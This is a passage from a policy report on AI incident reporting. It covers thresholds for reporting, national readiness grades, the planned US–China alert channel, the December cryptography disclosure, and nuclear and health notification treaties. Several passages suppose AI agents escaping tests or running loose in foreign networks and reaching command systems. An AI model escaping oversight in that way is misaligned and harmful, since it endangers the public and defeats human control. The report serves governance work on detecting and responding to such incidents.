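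The researchers who wrote the criteria also applied them, and they accept that others might have judged some cases differently. This makes two of the successes look doubtful. Neither the Grok episode nor the chatbot case scored above level 3 in any single category of harm, so the researchers escalated both on their own judgement. An official who kept to the written scale would have missed both.

The test also did not include a batch of minor incidents, so it provides little evidence of how many unimportant reports would meet the criteria. Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with people from several kinds of organisation as the next step, and those exercises should include some false alarms.

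### The readiness of 24 countries

Good thresholds are of little use without an office to receive reports and a plan for acting on them. The World Internet Conference assessed how many of 24 countries have either. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. They include the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

The assessment covers six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These contain 22 indicators, which the researchers split into 130 yes-or-no questions. They used public information about laws and institutions up to 31 August 2026, and records of what governments had done since January 2024. They graded each country S, A, B, C or D on each indicator, and describe the top two grades, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements".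 They did not combine the grades into an overall score or rank the countries.

For emergency response, the questions are whether a country has:

- an emergency plan that covers AI
- arrangements for government bodies to coordinate
- exercises with AI scenarios since 2024
- experience of handling an actual AI incident since 2024
- reviews or improvements after incidents
- records of restoring systems or checking that repairs worked.

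About 40% of the countries earned an A or better. An A requires the plan, at least one of coordination, review or recovery, and either an exercise or an actual incident. A country that has dealt with a real incident can therefore earn an A without ever having held an exercise. That seems too generous, because handling a deepfake scandal is poor practice for stopping an AI agent in a hospital network.

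Only about a quarter of the countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while about two-thirds have them for monitoring risks. Many governments therefore monitor risks without ensuring that the people who see a danger will report it.

The share of countries that learn from near misses may be even lower than a quarter. To earn an A for this indicator, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling actual incidents. It does not have to cover near misses, and it can earn even an S without covering them if it has responded officially to incidents in public databases. Local laws can also count, so California's statute could help the United States' grade even though no federal law requires developers to report.

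The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual conference the Chinese government started in 2014. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work, and the writing group came from institutions in China. The other contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as European universities and safety organisations, but nobody from an American frontier developer. These affiliations are a reason to check how the researchers graded China and its rivals, but not to dismiss the findings. The questions are specific, and the researchers recorded the document they relied on for each answer. They also published no ranking, so they had less to gain from favouring anyone.

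The larger problem is that the grades rely on public documents. Britain's main risk assessment is classified, and China may have held AI drills in private. The World Internet Conference accepts that a "no" means only that its researchers found no evidence. A "yes" can also mislead, because a published plan does not show whether staff are on call at night or can read an agent's logs. The cutoff also came before the US guidance and the British measures of October, so both countries may now be slightly better prepared than their grades suggest.

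### Whether wider thresholds would produce too many reports

If near misses are included, companies could bury the authorities in trivial reports. A cautious lawyer could apply the definition of a near miss from NIST, NSA and CISA to every blocked attempt by an agent to open a forbidden website, and one large test might produce thousands of these attempts. A company that feared a fine would have good reason to report them all. The EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in August, and officials who read 500 harmless reports in a week may only skim a serious one.

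So far, though, the error has been in the opposite direction, with California's threshold set too high to cover the best-known AI incident of the year. The number of serious cases also looks manageable, since OpenAI and Anthropic found few even when they searched millions of old records. Near misses must be more common, but developers can filter them before reporting.

Much of the problem disappears if different events have different deadlines. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that reporting duties should follow from the public purposes they serve. On that principle, a report meant to protect other people has to arrive within hours, even if it is incomplete. Reports of stolen weights, help with a mass-casualty weapon, or an agent loose in someone else's network belong in this group. A report meant to improve safety standards can wait for a monthly summary. In that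 summary, a developer could list each fault once with the number of times it occurred, so two thousand blocked attempts from one badly configured test would be a single entry.

Other dangerous industries have had to make similar choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries. It counts near misses as incidents and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The two can work together, with a legal duty covering the short list of urgent events and a voluntary channel taking in odd behaviour that a company cannot yet explain. An authority could also begin with a narrow duty and widen it later. Shaffer Shane proposed something like this for Britain, where a pilot database would have started with the most urgent gap and might eventually have collected AI incident reports from all regulators.

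Minor reports also make the serious ones easier to recognise. As Hoefer notes, a collection of near misses can show which alarming events rarely lead to harm and which safeguards keep failing. Officials could use this to stop asking for reports that proved useless. They would have much more trouble correcting a reporting threshold that was too high, because they would never see the incidents it excluded.

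## Warnings between governments: the US–China channel and the cryptography alert

An authority that learns of a severe incident may have to warn other countries as well as its own. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, but by early December neither had announced that the channel was working. By then the US government had already warned Britain after two American companies testing unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

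### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

During Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, writes that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue. China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the proposal.

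Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published their lists of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are almost the same:

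| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

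Neither government claimed that the channel already existed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence." The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless if "super intelligence" simply means AI, but a Chinese official who took the American term literally could conclude that an accident with an ordinary model did not qualify for the channel.

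The channel's design was still open. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something the United States would propose. On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the planned talks did not list these subjects.

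Bessent expected the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November, to advance the dialogue. The meeting seems to have added very little to the channel. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account does not mention the channel or any session of the AI dialogue, though the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

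Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed on basic safeguards, but nobody has published a list of them.

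The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go further than the November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's general phrase about human control. A rule about military decisions also would not alert Beijing when a company's agent escaped from a test. Trump and Xi's next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

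### What the two governments have not settled

The two governments have not made public who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent and He arranged the channel alongside a trade deal, probably because they were already meeting regularly. But finance officials do not run either country's response to a cyberattack. In the US, the State Department knows how to handle messages between governments at night, but the people who can read an agent's logs work for the NSA, CISA and CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry or the military might receive a message that the Cyberspace Administration needed.

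The two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI agent got into a network serving both a city and a naval base, officials might not know whether to use the military line or the AI channel. They could use both if the people at each end had agreed beforehand to compare messages.

The threshold has changed each time officials have described the channel. In September Bessent proposed notices about national security events, which would exclude something like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The summit documents refer to incidents of any size. In November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, emphasized misuse instead. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports him saying that the leaders had agreed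 to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which does not obviously cover an agent that breaks out of a test.

The phrase "its own models" is also hard to apply to models that anyone can download. Suppose a criminal in Brazil used a Chinese open model to attack American hospitals. The developer would probably see nothing, so Beijing would have nothing to report. It would be more useful for Washington to ask China for help in understanding the model.

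Questions may matter as much as notices in other cases too. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had to ask Washington whether an American developer was responsible for the attack. At first even OpenAI did not know the agents were its own, so US officials would have had to call the developers one by one.

How to respond to an alert is just as unclear. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, and that one of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even if Washington accurately reported that a runaway agent had entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would still need to know whether the Americans were stopping it, whether they wanted technical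 data in return, and when they would call again.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The usual model for the channel is a pair of offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, explains that the American and Russian centers keep a secure link open around the clock and use it mainly for notices that arms control agreements require. A typical message gives advance notice of a missile launch. Duty officers use set formats, so the recipient knows at once what kind of event a message concerns. The American officers work in the State Department and pass messages on to the people who need them, but do not negotiate.

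Journalists have also compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline, which opened in 1963 as a teleprinter link, is for leaders in a crisis. Staff at the centers handle ordinary notices every week, which makes them less likely to mishandle an urgent one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, similarly argues that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an AI emergency. The two governments could practice with test messages and reports of minor incidents.

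In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers, which already dealt with missiles, for questions about cyber incidents that worried either country. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received the message but denied that it had interfered.

The link has also survived very bad relations. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement. That suggests a narrow promise that serves both countries may outlast a more ambitious one.

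Al-Sayed objects to the comparison mainly because governments control their own missiles, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. A military knows the time and place of a launch it plans, but the White House may know nothing about an escaped agent until a company tells it. She concludes that copying the nuclear model is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. She also worries that a channel between states would draw attention away from the developer whose failure caused the incident.

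"Pointless" seems too strong. A government that knows nothing can still make inquiries when asked, and American companies report some incidents voluntarily. But she is right that the channel can only pass on what governments know. A faster link to Beijing would not have helped OpenAI notice its own agents sooner.

The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. Treaties specify which launches and movements a country must announce, but no treaty defines an AI incident. Countries usually send missile notices in advance, while an AI accident surprises even its operator. The receiving country can also track a missile with radar and satellites, but a notice about an AI agent may describe events inside a company's servers that no foreign government can see.

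Al-Sayed does see one benefit in the centers' short, standard messages. To design a similar form for AI, officials would have to decide which facts to include and who would supply them, which might lead them to fix problems in their domestic arrangements. For example, an American official might discover before an emergency that no agency could fill in the box for "model involved."

### Could the channel stop an accident from becoming a conflict?

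The best reason to build the channel is that an AI accident could look like an attack. In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that either government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it. They were concerned about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that they proposed setting up a hotline, putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over major cyberattacks.

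Al-Sayed explains how an incident at a company could become this serious. Some civilian networks also carry military or nuclear communications, so an agent could reach a command system even if no one directed it there. She adds that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very severe consequences. A nuclear exchange over an escaped agent is unlikely, but even a small chance of one would justify the modest cost of a few duty officers and a secure line.

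An early message could keep one government from mistaking an AI incident for an operation by the other. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems from servers in Virginia, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from the United States and could reasonably suspect US intelligence services. The US government could tell them which company was running the agents, which addresses the traffic came from and when the company would shut the agents down.

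Beijing would have no reason to simply trust this explanation, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack might give the same one. But Beijing could check some of the details. If the intrusion stopped at the stated time and the addresses matched, the explanation would be more believable. If the attack continued, the message would have gained the attacker very little time.

Distrust is the strongest reason for doubt. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the two countries could start by sharing non-sensitive technical information but warns that distrust could slow even this.

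China has refused to use such links before. The US and Chinese militaries had had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers. A Chinese government that had just found a foreign AI agent in its power grid might again want to show anger before it agreed to talk, so it would help to have technical staff who could keep exchanging facts while their leaders refused to speak.

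Secrecy would limit what the two countries told each other. A full account of an escape could reveal what an unreleased American model can do. The developer would want to hide that from Chinese competitors, and the US government would want to hide it from Chinese intelligence. A warning about a damaged Chinese network would show an adversary where the network was weak. Officials could leave out most of this and still send a useful alert, because the recipient mainly needs to know what the agent is doing and how to stop it.

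Trump's opposition to global rules is a smaller obstacle than it appears, because a duty to warn China about an accident would not restrict what American companies can build, and his own Treasury secretary proposed the channel. His opposition may still make it harder to add anything that sounds like regulation, such as requiring developers to report to the US government first. Xi speaks more favorably of cooperation, but he has not publicly committed China to any particular kind of alert either.

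Other countries would also receive no warning through the channel unless Washington or Beijing passed it on. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested others might follow the precedent. Agreements between pairs of countries would help, but connecting every pair among fifty countries would take 1,225 of them, which is one reason for proposals to cover many countries in a single plan.

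### The cryptography alert of December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

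This was a hazard in the OECD's sense and not a control incident. It is still the clearest example in 2026 of a warning about the abilities of AI that passed from companies to one government and then to another. The public record allows only a partial reconstruction:

| Step | Date | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company finds weaknesses | Not public | The company |
| The companies tell Washington | Not public, but before the announcement | US government |
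| The NSA urges the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography | 2 December | Operators of those networks, though not necessarily the reason |
| Washington briefs Britain | Not public | The NCSC |
| The companies make their announcement | 5 December | Everyone, without the technical details |

The NSA's advice was probably a response to the discovery, given the timing. The briefing to Britain may have come before or after that advice. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC then confirmed the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The NCSC agreed there was no immediate threat. Its confirmation was valuable because it came from a government agency with its own cryptographers, so people outside the United States did not have to rely solely on the two companies and Washington.

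Only the United States and Britain are publicly known to have received a confidential warning. Australia, Canada and New Zealand share a great deal of intelligence with both, so they may well have received one too. Other allies may also have been warned. Nothing published indicates that the United States told China, and neither government has mentioned using the incident channel.

A warning sent this way can arrive quickly, because allied agencies already have secure links and know how to handle secrets. But which countries receive it depends on how much Washington trusts them, not on how much they need it. Banks in India and hospitals in Brazil may depend on the same algorithms as those in Britain. Britain might not be able to warn India or Brazil either, because intelligence agencies normally need permission from the country that supplied a secret before passing it on.

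The companies naturally told the US government first, since both are American and the NSA has the expertise to judge their results. This also gave Washington control over the next step. The NSA protects American networks, but it also collects intelligence by breaking other countries' codes, so it could gain from a weakness that foreign governments didn't know about. There is no evidence that it delayed a warning for this reason, but a government that learned of the problem from the news on 5 December could reasonably wonder how long others had known.

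Withholding the methods was reasonable. With an ordinary software flaw, researchers usually tell the maker, wait for a fix and then publish. No single company can fix an algorithm that millions of systems use, and replacing it can take years. If the companies had published their methods in December, criminals and intelligence agencies could have tried them against every system that had not yet replaced the algorithm.

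The secrecy also did less damage than it might have, because the remedy is public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which anyone can use and which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving to these standards in the first half of 2027. A Brazilian hospital can start moving to them without knowing which older algorithm has failed, but until it knows, it cannot decide which of its systems to fix first.

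The lack of detail also made alarm more likely. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, fell sharply. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings had not broken a standard widely used in online finance. The governments could have confirmed this in an official statement without revealing the methods, if they had been willing to.

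The US–China channel may well not have covered this warning even if it had been running. Bessent described alerts about serious incidents, and a laboratory discovery may not count as one. If a Chinese company made the next discovery, Beijing would hear first and, like Washington, could decide whether to tell anyone else. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, and have restricted the sharing of unpublished flaws with organisations abroad.

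## How nuclear and health emergencies are reported across borders

No treaty obliged the US government to tell other countries about the weaknesses in cryptography, so it could choose whom to warn. But governments must report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks under rules that have been in force for decades. Those rules have worked in some emergencies and failed in others, and only parts of them would suit AI.

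### The nuclear conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Other countries learned of it two days later, after a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout and officials there began asking questions. That September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear energy, adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing assistance after one. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three countries and took effect in about a month, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance treaty took effect in February 1987 and has 131 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

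Under the notification treaty, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a country must give notice of an accident if:

- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to
- the material has crossed a border or may do so
- it could affect radiological safety in another country.

A government therefore has to report before anybody is hurt, and sometimes before anything has leaked. But it decides for itself whether these conditions are met, and the treaty sets no numerical threshold. The treaty also sets no deadline in hours and requires only that governments report "forthwith".

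The reporting country first notifies the IAEA and any country that the accident may affect of the accident's nature, time and place. It must then promptly send more detail, including the facility involved, the likely cause, the characteristics of the release, weather forecasts, monitoring results and protective measures. It needs to send only what it knows at the time, but must send updates until the emergency ends.

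Most of this information has an equivalent in AI. A government could report the model and its developer, the probable cause, the systems an agent had reached and the steps the developer had taken. The weather forecast has no equivalent, because nobody has a tested way to predict where an escaped agent will go next.

The IAEA passes each notice on to its members and to any other country at risk. It also keeps a list of national contact points, which must be available at all times. This resembles the work of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but for many countries. The treaty does not let the IAEA investigate an accident that a country has not reported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 at levels too low to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to a probable source in the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no country has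 reported an accident that would explain it.

The assistance treaty may be easier to copy for AI. The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (text from the Centre for International Law) lets a country ask for help even if the accident began elsewhere. Governments tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. Both sides must protect confidential information. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory. It also handles lawsuits against the helpers, except in cases of wilful misconduct, though countries can opt out of this provision.

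If an AI agent were active in the computers of several Kenyan hospitals and Kenya asked Britain for help, British experts might have to shut down patient record systems to remove it. They would hesitate if a hospital could sue them for doing so. An AI treaty would need to protect both these experts and the developer's engineers, who may be the only people able to interpret the agent's logs. The engineers' protection should cover only their work as helpers, or a developer could use it to escape liability for the original incident.

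### The event scale and Fukushima

In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a scale that lets the public compare nuclear events. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
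| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor faults in safety equipment |

The ratings cover harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems, so near misses can be rated too. At Forsmark in 2006, two of four backup generators failed when a reactor lost its outside power supply. Sweden rated the event at level 2 even though nothing leaked. The five-level scale that Gomez and colleagues tested for AI scores only harm, so an agent that escaped and did no damage would score very low. A better AI scale would also score how many safeguards had failed.

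Such a scale would be less useful in the first days of an emergency, when the facts needed for a rating are still missing. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. A government that had planned its response around the first rating would have prepared for an accident with only local consequences.

Japan told the IAEA about the emergency on 11 March, the day the tsunami struck, but gave it little information afterwards. The tsunami had cut the power to many instruments, so even the plant's owner, TEPCO, did not know the condition of its reactors. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, publicly asked Japan for faster and fuller information and flew to Tokyo. Other governments made their own estimates of the danger. The United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away from the plant, while Japan evacuated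 people within 20 kilometres. In April, South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before TEPCO released slightly contaminated water into the sea.

During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the IAEA could do little more than pass on what Japan sent, because its emergency role did not include predicting how an accident might develop until its members added that task later that year. TEPCO, the plant's operator, did not acknowledge until May that fuel had melted, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". A government could similarly meet every deadline in an AI treaty and still send other countries a misleading account if the developer had given it one.

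### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers the International Health Regulations. When the respiratory disease SARS appeared in 2002, they required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 governments replaced them with rules that cover any event that might endanger health across borders, including chemical and radiological accidents. The current Regulations have 197 parties and bind WHO members unless they object in time.

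Countries must report even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The country must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to send the notice, so the WHO should be notified within three days of officials receiving the report. Officials do not have to know the cause before they notify. The British government's guidance, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), applies the questions to clusters of severe respiratory illness with no known cause.

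Each country has a "national focal point", an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Britain's is the UK Health Security Agency, which consults disease specialists and gets the health ministry's approval before it sends a notice. It can discuss a strongly suspected case of a listed disease with the WHO before a laboratory confirms it. Getting the ministry's approval could delay a notice, but the 24-hour limit still applies.

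The WHO can ask a government to verify reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for an official notice. The government has 24 hours to reply. If the government refuses the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Otherwise the WHO generally keeps a country's notice confidential until the disease has spread internationally, containment looks unlikely to work, or the event becomes an international emergency.

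Many of the AI incidents of 2026 came to light through victims, researchers or journalists, so an AI authority would need the same right to open an inquiry based on an outside report. It would also need the power to question governments. A Chinese or American official could meet the 24-hour deadline by denying everything, but the denial would be on record if evidence appeared later.

### Declaring an international emergency

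The WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an extraordinary event threatens to spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general first consults the countries where the event is happening. If the two sides cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general can still declare the emergency after hearing from a committee of experts.

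The procedure worked quickly in May 2026, when a rare type of Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and had reached Uganda. According to the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese outbreak and two in Uganda, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than officials had counted. The director-general declared an emergency on 17 May, before the expert committee had met and despite "significant uncertainties" about how far the disease had spread. The committee's recommendations followed on 22 May, in the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

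A declaration draws attention and helps bring in money and staff, but its recommendations are not binding. The epidemic continued after the declaration, and in late November WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations and calling for better security for the response.

In June 2024, governments adopted amendments that added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that spreads widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and causes serious disruption. The WHO decided in May 2026 that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify. During the negotiations, governments rejected a lower level for events that need international advice but are not yet emergencies. An alert system for AI would probably need this lower level, since most of the incidents of 2026 needed a warning, not a joint response. The amendments also require each country to choose a national authority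 to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and they create a committee that can help countries carry out the Regulations but can't punish anyone.

The United States started the process of amending the International Health Regulations, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). By then eleven countries, including the United States, had rejected them. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, but the American objection was political. The United States then left the WHO in January 2026. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI agreement, which would depend heavily on the country with the leading developers, although the United States did propose an incident channel with China later that year.

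### What the start of COVID-19 showed

On 31 December 2019, the WHO found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for information on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced most or all of the virus's genome by then, but nobody published it until 11 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. The WHO's experts were divided when they met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January.

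The WHO learned of the outbreak quickly because it was looking for outside reports. It had much more trouble getting the details it needed to judge the danger, and it could not compel China to supply them. Fear of blame within China, which led police to reprimand Li Wenliang, probably explains the early silence in Wuhan better than fear of foreign trade restrictions does. But both fears discourage reporting, because the people with the most information expect to suffer for sharing it.

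South Africa faced foreign travel restrictions after it reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa the next day, and many other countries followed. The South African government complained that the world was punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. After seeing this, a health minister in another country could reasonably have decided to wait for more evidence before reporting the next variant.

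The WHO tries to limit the harm countries suffer for reporting an outbreak. In its Ebola declaration, it thanked the Congolese and Ugandan governments for their frankness and told other countries not to close their borders or restrict trade, but it can't enforce this advice. Reporting an AI incident can harm the developer as well as its government. If the United States reported that a company had lost control of a model, other countries might ban the company's services, its competitors would benefit, and plaintiffs could use the report in court. Countries that wanted early warnings would have to promise in advance not to punish the sender merely for reporting, and some would find that promise hard to keep during a trade dispute.

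### A theft of model weights

Officials could adapt the four health questions to the earlier example of stolen model weights, in which four months passed between the theft and the attack on hospitals. Once the developer had discovered the theft, an official might have answered as follows:

| Adapted question | Answer | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Could the effect be serious? | Probably | Nobody has been hurt, and the thief may lack the computers or skill to use the model |
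| Is the theft unusual or unexpected? | Yes | There is no agreed count of earlier thefts |
| Could the danger spread to other countries? | Yes | The thief's location is unknown, but a copy can cross any border |
| Might other countries impose restrictions? | Unclear | No government has an established policy for such a case |

The official could answer yes to two of the questions with fair confidence, so the government would have to notify other countries months before the attack, whereas California's law would require a report only after an injury. The official would also not need to know who the thief was.

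The question about seriousness is the hardest to answer. The developer may have tested the model with its safeguards in place, but the thief can remove them. The answer also depends on which models anyone can already download. Epidemiologists can estimate how deadly a disease is from its first patients, but an attack may be the first evidence of what a thief has done with a model.

The question about spread causes the opposite problem, because almost any dangerous software can cross a border and officials would answer yes nearly every time. The question works for diseases because many outbreaks stay in one place. For software, the rule would in effect require only one more yes, and the first theft of a weak, obsolete model might qualify just because it was unusual. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone outside the country needs to act. For stolen weights, the answer would be yes if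 foreign cloud companies could look for the model or foreign hospitals could fix the flaws it might exploit.

The question about restrictions exists because unjustified travel bans are harmful themselves, and early notice lets the WHO advise against them. After the theft, a foreign government might ban the developer's products, but that would not stop a copy running on a criminal's machines. The question would make more sense for an agent that was still loose, since other countries might cut network connections or block a cloud provider that their own businesses depended on.

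Governments could require notice of every theft of a model above an agreed level of capability, without going through the questions first, as they do for smallpox. They would need to update that level often, and they could keep the questions for incidents that aren't listed.

### Acting before the threat is well understood

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that governments and companies can prepare to work together even if, as critics of an AI regime may object, nobody yet understands the danger well enough to write rules for it. Developers' safety policies mostly cover prevention, such as the tests a model must pass before release, and include little about what other organisations would do if prevention failed. Companies and governments can tell one another how they would respond to a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is.

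The health and nuclear regimes are part of the case for this. Under them, countries commit in advance to report, use compatible procedures, and have a permanent place to share information. The IAEA's scale gives them a common vocabulary, so they do not have to negotiate the meaning of "serious" during a crisis. The health regime's questions are stronger evidence than the nuclear treaty, because officials can apply them to a disease that nobody has identified, whereas physicists already understood radiation well in 1986.

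Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much would be enough, even though they all wanted to succeed. Mengesha argues that uncertainty about what others would do made each player less willing to contribute. Sharing plans could reduce that uncertainty but would not reveal where the dangerous threshold was, so the experiments support only part of the argument.

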